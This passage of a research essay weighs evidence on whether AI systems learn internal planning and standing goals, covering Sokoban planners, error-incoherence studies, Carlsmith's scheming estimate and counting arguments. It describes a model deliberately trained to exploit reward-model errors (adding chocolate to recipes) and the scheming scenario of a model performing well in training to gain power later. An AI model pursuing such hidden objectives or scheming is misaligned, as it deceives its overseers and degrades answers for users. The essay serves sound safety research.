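Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The four tasks were writing essays, summarizing grant proposals, reporting on technical failures, and translating from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the promises.

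The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best vs not doing so | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" vs "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause vs no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

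The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do its best improved it in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could recognise better work.

The same kind of promise lowered the quality of models' work when the cause was harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. This weakens the objection that a model has no reason to believe in an imaginary sponsor. It is also the closest these experiments come to showing an aim that models sacrifice quality to pursue. But the drop may still be a trained reaction to harmful text, or a partial refusal, since the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

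The result also covers only writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A preference may influence choices directly related to it without making the model try harder at other tasks. A worrying persistent goal would have to affect more than those choices, because a model with such a goal should also pursue the means of achieving it.

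### Failures that don't point anywhere

If a model had a wrong standing goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do by running the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong option each time has high variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It runs from 0, where all the error comes from bias, to 1, where all of it comes from variance.

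The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

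Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance drops from 0.10 to 0.06, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. Even when incoherence is high, a small share of the errors can be consistent, and these could be the dangerous ones.

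Most of the tasks had a known right answer, such as a correct option or a program that passes its tests, so they were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Open-ended safety questions might have revealed one, but there the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied, because measuring bias requires a right answer to compare against. Still, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a firm aim of staying switched on.

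A goal can stay the same while results vary. A burglar who tries a different window each night, and usually fails to get in, has the same goal each night. The study measured outcomes, so it would classify much of this behavior as incoherence. To detect a constant goal, researchers would need to look at what each attempt was meant to achieve.

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to mesa-optimization. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a hand-written optimizer finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each transformer continue from its own steps. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

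In this experiment, every training example pointed to the same objective, so the transformers had no plausible wrong objective to learn. The experiment shows that when the objective is clear, pursuing it steadily can be harder to learn than the objective itself. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, ran capably but towards the wrong place.

The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. They didn't investigate why incoherence rises, and they expect that bias from a badly chosen training objective could dominate as models improve. Averaging E attempts at a question reduced variance to about 1/E of the original, so a model that checks and corrects its own work could become more coherent. They doubt that averaging would help much with real-world actions, which an agent often can't undo.

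### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also deliberately give a model a standing goal and see whether others can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with a model whose goal was to please reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human raters.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

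The model's behaviour on errors it wasn't trained on is the best evidence that it had one aim rather than a collection of habits. An aim of doing whatever reward models like would carry over to an unrelated quirk in another kind of text, whereas a habit of adding chocolate to recipes wouldn't. Pursuing this aim also makes some answers worse for the user, as when the model adds chocolate to a dish that doesn't need it.

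Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to the transcoder in the rhyming study. The fourth team could query the model but did not have its weights or training data.

The objective the teams found consists of knowledge about what reward models like and a tendency to act on that knowledge in many kinds of task, so it doesn't resemble a chess program's scoring function. It is still far more specific than anything researchers have found by measuring preferences. It also counts against the stronger version of Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism, although they could reply that "please the reward model" is only one of several descriptions that fit.

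The main criticism is that the goal was unusually easy to find. The researchers had installed it using documents that described it plainly, and the successful teams could search those documents. A goal that arose by accident might not be described anywhere in the training data. The exercise also can't show how often an audit would wrongly report an objective in a model that doesn't have one.

The hidden objective is not a clear case of claim 7 either. The second stage of training rewarded the model for exploiting errors, and the model extended that behavior to new cases. Its aim conflicted with what users want from an assistant, but the researchers had given it that aim on purpose.

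### A planner and a standing goal in one system

No published study appears to have located both a planner and a goal that persists across tasks in the same system. Researchers have located the Sokoban network's planner but not its goal, and that network has only ever had one task. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, but a user had asked for the couplet, so the goal may have come from the prompt. Marks and colleagues' model had a persistent objective, but the audit looked for that objective, not for a search process that used it.

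That model would be a good place to look for both. Researchers could ask it for a recipe and check whether features for chocolate are active before it starts on the ingredients, as "rabbit" was before the second line of the couplet. They could then suppress the features that represent reward models' supposed preferences. If the model planned a sensible recipe without chocolate, and the same edit removed its other quirks in poems and code, a single standing goal would be shaping its plans. If removing each quirk took a separate edit, the model would more likely have a set of separate habits, even though it can describe them all as one aim.

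## How much the findings should change estimates

Estimating how likely capable AI systems are to have their own objectives requires combining evidence about planners with evidence about goals from other systems. How much the planning results should change that estimate depends on the prior estimate. Researchers had argued about mesa-optimizers for years before anyone could examine the internals of a candidate.

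### Reasons to expect search, and reasons not to

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of their 2019 paper on when mesa-optimizers should appear, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can come to choose good actions. Training can tune its responses in advance, or it can build a search that works out responses during use. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network doesn't need search to play it. Most chess positions are new to the player, so Hubinger and colleagues thought a plain reinforcement learning agent that played chess well would plausibly need something like an internal tree search.

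They illustrate this with a toy model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training has a total budget of P bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and training spreads the rest of the budget over all N situations:

bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

To see the effect, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², which are numbers chosen only for illustration.

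| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing in the narrow environment but gives a tenfold gain in the varied one. This result depends on the assumption that building a search takes the same effort however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model relies on many questionable simplifications.

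Their other main reason is compression, which is also the starting point of Wentworth's later argument. A list of every turn in a long maze takes longer to write down than a general method for finding paths. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general path-finder even from a single maze. They also suggest that a network which predicts people has to model optimizers, and might reuse that model to do its own optimizing.

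However, search uses computation every time the network runs. In 2019, developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the results as heuristics. Gradient descent may also be unable to find a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

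Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) goes further. It argues that an agent that has a memory, sees the results of its own actions and trains on varied tasks can learn to adapt within a task, which amounts to running a second learning algorithm in its activations. Most reinforcement learning meets those conditions. The post offers only "weak indications" that such agents also plan. One is that the Sokoban network improved when given extra thinking time, which the post calls pretty weak evidence because it is purely behavioural. It calls for someone to look inside such an agent.

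Taufeeque and colleagues did so, and they showed that training can reach a planner in at least one case. Five runs from different starting weights all produced the same kind of planner. But their Sokoban setup meets nearly every condition that Hubinger and colleagues listed as favourable. The puzzle branches, the training levels are varied, the network has a memory, and its small shared kernels force it to compress. The finding therefore confirms the 2019 account where Hubinger and colleagues were most confident. It is much weaker evidence about a large network without a memory of that kind.

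### Clean and messy goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. This applies only if the model is already coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human, and if its developers trained it by ordinary methods on varied, long real-world tasks. Someone who doubts that training produces coherent goals should use a lower figure.

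Carlsmith's section *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* in that report describes two ways a model could have goals. In the clean version, the model has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In the messy version, its apparent goals come from a mix of heuristics, impulses and habits, with no clear line between what it wants and what it knows how to do. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never seen, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

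He expects varied tasks to favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, and the need for speed and efficiency within a limited range of tasks to favour heuristics. For example, a bond trader's instincts can beat careful calculation in bonds but would fail in cryptocurrency. Even somewhat superhuman systems may therefore remain a messy mix of explicit reasoning and heuristics.

Messiness weakens some of the arguments for scheming. In a messy model, no single slot holds the goal, so training could not turn a harmless model into a schemer with one small change to that slot. A schemer, which only pretends to share its trainers' aims, might also score lower in training if its values and skills are mixed together. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for work on a factory farm, one who loves animals and wants the wage to donate to animal charities, and one who enjoys the work. The animal lover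 will probably perform worse despite trying hard, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals.

The Sokoban network is the most thoroughly examined learned planner so far, and its goal looks more messy than clean. The channels that represent its routes also select among them, and nobody has found a separate slot that stores the goal. Messy goals don't guarantee safety, since, as Carlsmith points out, humans have messy goals and can still seek power.

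### Counting possible goals

One argument for expecting unintended goals doesn't depend on evidence from inside networks. A model that performs well because it shares its trainers' goals must have fairly specific goals, but one that performs well in order to gain power later could have almost any goal. Since there are more goals of the second kind, training will probably produce one of them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions fit all 992 examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers on other problems, yet the network learned to add.

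Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored under 53% on the test set, where guessing scores 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. Bad networks therefore existed close to the good one, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Because training doesn't pick more or less evenly among the possible networks, counting them doesn't predict which kind it will produce.

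Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea of a goal slot. A search that could serve any goal has to keep information that its actual goal never uses, so they expect training to prefer something more specialised. Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any general way. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates the odds that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. The chosen plan depends on the proposals as much as on the classifier. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it would probably pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, and not a plan to blackmail the management.

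The Sokoban results support Belrose and Pope here, because the way the network builds routes shaped which route it kept. But the hospital example is less reassuring than they intend, since a hospital that never operates is also a disaster. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters answered that a careful counting argument gives more weight to simpler goals. The argument then no longer implies that networks fail to learn, because simple rules like addition get most of the weight. But the simplest goal may not be the intended one. Another commenter pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few percent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Many odd policies would also have fit those levels, but training didn't produce them.

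CoinRun can't settle the matter for more capable systems. A system that understands it is in training could behave well in every level while having a different goal, so varied levels would not expose it. The CoinRun agent was far from capable of this. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 post, nevertheless puts the evidential value of the counting argument for scheming at about zero. In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the general form of the argument and limited it to cases without a strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Both sides could accept that limit, but they disagree about whether training provides such a reason, and experiments on planning don't address that.

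### What the researchers concluded

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the Sokoban researchers, explained why he started that work in a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023). He called learned planning the most likely source of existential risk that doesn't involve human intervention, but added that such risk is far from most of the total. He wanted to test whether models acquire long-term goals in practice. His method was to build toy networks with a known reward inside them, check that interpretability tools could find it, and then try the tools on more realistic networks. He avoided language models because their goals seemed hard to probe.

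He also stated a hypothesis in advance, which makes the later results more informative. He expected the network to contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it served the objective, and he hoped probes could detect both. His group found the candidate plans. It also looked for separate evaluations but found only route activations that partly serve the same purpose. On the podcast AXRP (2025), he said he still aimed to use interpretability to detect what a network wants and what it might be scheming towards.

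Taufeeque and colleagues are much more guarded about the systems people worry about than about their own network. They write that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that whether those agents internally optimize a goal "is unresolved".

Garriga-Alonso has since become less worried about current systems. In the classic story, an AI may become a mesa-optimizer with an arbitrary goal. His late 2025 post *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* contrasts this story with the models he sees, which he finds "really nice and somewhat naive". He argues that AI systems are basically coming to intend what people want, and asks why models that have never had thoughts of taking over should suddenly start having them. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*,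 his page at the research training programme MATS, gives a more qualified view, that alignment is solved for models in the current paradigm but some risk remains from future ones.

His reassurance comes from the behaviour of language models, not from anything in the Sokoban network. The two conclusions are compatible, because a network can plan without having goals its trainers would object to. But good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence about the aims of a system capable enough to gain from hiding them. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default?*, a critic named Simon replied that people may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and that current methods are too weak to scale.

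Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Rohin Shah gave no number in his exchange with John Wentworth, but he expected search to play a minor role in real systems.

### Splitting the estimate

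These opinions are hard to compare because they concern different events. Carlsmith's 25% assumes a coherent goal, while Belrose and Pope's 0.1% assumes nothing of the kind. Splitting the estimate into factors shows which part each piece of evidence bears on:

P = S × G × D

S is the probability that capable AI systems run an internal search. G is the probability that, if they do, the search serves a standing goal of their own. D is the probability that, given both, the goal differs from the one people intended. D is slightly broader than the probability of a mismatch with the base objective, since it also covers a system that correctly learned a base objective that was badly chosen.

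Illustrative estimates before the findings might be 0.3 for S, 0.4 for G and 0.3 for D, though nobody has measured any of these. Their product is 0.036, or about one chance in 28.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's initial odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, which can be converted back to a probability. S has an initial probability of 0.3, so its odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the planning results are ten times as likely when capable systems search as when they don't, the odds rise to 4.3 and the probability to 0.81.

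Suppose also that the findings favour G slightly, with a ratio of 1.2, and are not evidence for or against D, so its ratio is 1. G then rises to 0.44, D stays at 0.3, and the product is about 0.108. That is three times the starting figure, and nearly all of the increase comes from S.

More evidence for S can't raise the estimate much further. If researchers became certain that capable systems search, but learned nothing about their goals, the product would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the ratio for S is 2 instead of 10, the result is only about 0.06.

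The size of the update also depends on the starting value of S. Someone who put S at 0.05 and accepted the ratio of 10 should raise it to 0.34, which multiplies the final estimate by seven, while someone who started at 0.9 should raise the final estimate by only a tenth. The planning results should therefore matter most to people who doubted that training could produce search at all. They do little to settle Carlsmith's dispute with Belrose and Pope, which is mainly about goals.

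The product also leaves out systems without search. Hubinger and colleagues allowed that something other than search might push a system steadily towards a bad outcome, and Carlsmith's messy goals are one way that could happen. Suppose a system without search has a 0.05 chance of doing so. The total before the findings is then 0.036 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.071. If S rises to 0.81 and nothing else changes, the total becomes 0.107. Total risk grows by half, while the part that runs through search grows 2.7 times. Evidence for search partly moves risk from systems without search to systems with it.

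### Why a ratio of ten is too high

The Sokoban researchers chose their network deliberately. Taufeeque and colleagues explain in their slides that they chose Sokoban because people use it as a benchmark for planning algorithms, because the network already showed planning-like behaviour, and because its small size makes it easier to study. By the time of his 2023 talk, Garriga-Alonso was already sure that such networks had some iterative way of improving their actions. A ratio of 10 for S would be reasonable if someone had picked a network at random, looked inside and found a planner, but anyone who had accepted the behavioural evidence from 2019 had already made most of this update.

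The network's design also helps, because repeating the same computation suits growing a route one square at a time. A transformer can't loop in that way before it produces a token. Leela's chess network looks ahead without such a loop, so repetition isn't essential, but the evidence that Leela's network compares several lines of play is weaker.

Publication adds another bias, because teams are more likely to publish when they find planning than when they don't. Suppose researchers examine ten networks and publish only successes. If one network in twenty plans, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. If half of all networks plan, the chance is 0.999, so a published success is only about 2.5 times as likely as in the first case. If researchers had instead examined one network chosen at random, finding planning would be 10 times as likely (0.5/0.05).

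Nobody knows how many teams have looked for learned planning and given up. This seems to be less of a problem in language model research, where people do publish failures, as Jacopin did on rhyme planning.

Researchers can also find what they built their tools to find, as Taufeeque and colleagues noticed with the earlier Sokoban probes. Suppose a method detects planning in 90% of networks that plan and falsely detects it in 30% of networks that don't. A positive result from it can't have a likelihood ratio above 3. The Sokoban evidence is stronger than that because interventions confirmed the plan. Evidence about goals is weaker. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, a test's results may reflect the goals its designers thought to look for.

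### The case for a larger update

An existence proof in a small network may be stronger evidence than these discounts suggest. The Sokoban network is about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, and it learned to plan through plain reinforcement learning. If training can produce a planner in a network that small, larger networks with longer and more varied training should learn to plan more easily. One of the strongest reasons for a low S was the worry that gradient descent can't assemble a search step by step, and that worry now looks much weaker.

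A larger network can also be less likely to learn search, because it has room for more heuristics. According to Hubinger and colleagues, limited capacity is one of the pressures towards a compressed policy, and search is compressed. But the limited evidence on this suggests that larger networks still learn to plan. Leela's network has about 85 times as many weights as the Sokoban network and still looks ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found more latent planning in larger language models than in smaller ones.

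A ratio of about 3 for S seems fair. The existence proof deserves weight, but the researchers found it where theory and earlier behaviour had given them reason to look. The answer also depends on what counts as internal. Language models openly list options and choose between them in the reasoning they write out. If that reasoning counts, the probability of S is already close to 1 and the Sokoban network adds almost nothing to it.

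The Sokoban network provides almost no evidence about G. It was trained on one game with one goal, so we can't tell whether its search serves a standing goal or would accept any goal. Language models provide more direct evidence, which leans against G. The plans researchers have found in them serve goals from the prompt, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did not clearly work harder for outcomes they preferred. The hidden objective that Marks and colleagues installed shows that a language model can have a standing goal, but not that ordinary training produces one. A ratio of about 0.8 accounts for this evidence.

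For D, the ratio should stay at 1, since the varied Sokoban levels had already ruled out the easiest wrong goals. The CoinRun results belong in the starting estimate, because they predate the planning work and came from agents that nobody had shown to plan.

| Factor | Starting estimate | Ratio at face value | Result | Discounted ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.30 | 10 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.56 |
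| G | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.036 | | 0.108 | | 0.059 |

With the discounted ratios, the estimate rises from about 4% to about 6%. These figures are rough, but people who start with other moderate values will get a change of fairly similar size, because the evidence raises one factor and slightly lowers another.

### What would move each factor

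S would change most if researchers chose their networks before looking and published every result. They could run the same tests on twenty networks, some trained on puzzles and some on tasks where habits are enough. They would also need to test hand-built planners and networks known not to plan, to measure how often the method misses a planner or reports a false one. Garriga-Alonso's toy networks were a start on this, though he came to think them unrealistic. A search for plans in a large transformer's activations, on long tasks it wasn't selected for, would count for more than another study of a game-playing network. That would be true even if the search found no plans, as long as the method had already detected plans in known planners.

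A single result could change G more than any other factor, because so little evidence about it exists. To raise G, researchers would have to edit one representation in a language model and find that its plans on unrelated requests change together. The model would have to come from ordinary training, since a deliberately installed goal is weak evidence of how often goals arise on their own. If instead the model's plans on every task came from the prompt, and a new prompt removed all trace of the old aim, G should fall well below 0.4.

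D depends on whether training can produce a planner with an unintended goal and, above all, on how often it does. Training the Sokoban network on levels where every target is beside one wall could produce one, but it wouldn't show how often such planners arise. Recovering standing goals from many normally trained models and comparing them with what their developers intended would change D much more, in either direction. Researchers first need a reliable way to recover such goals.
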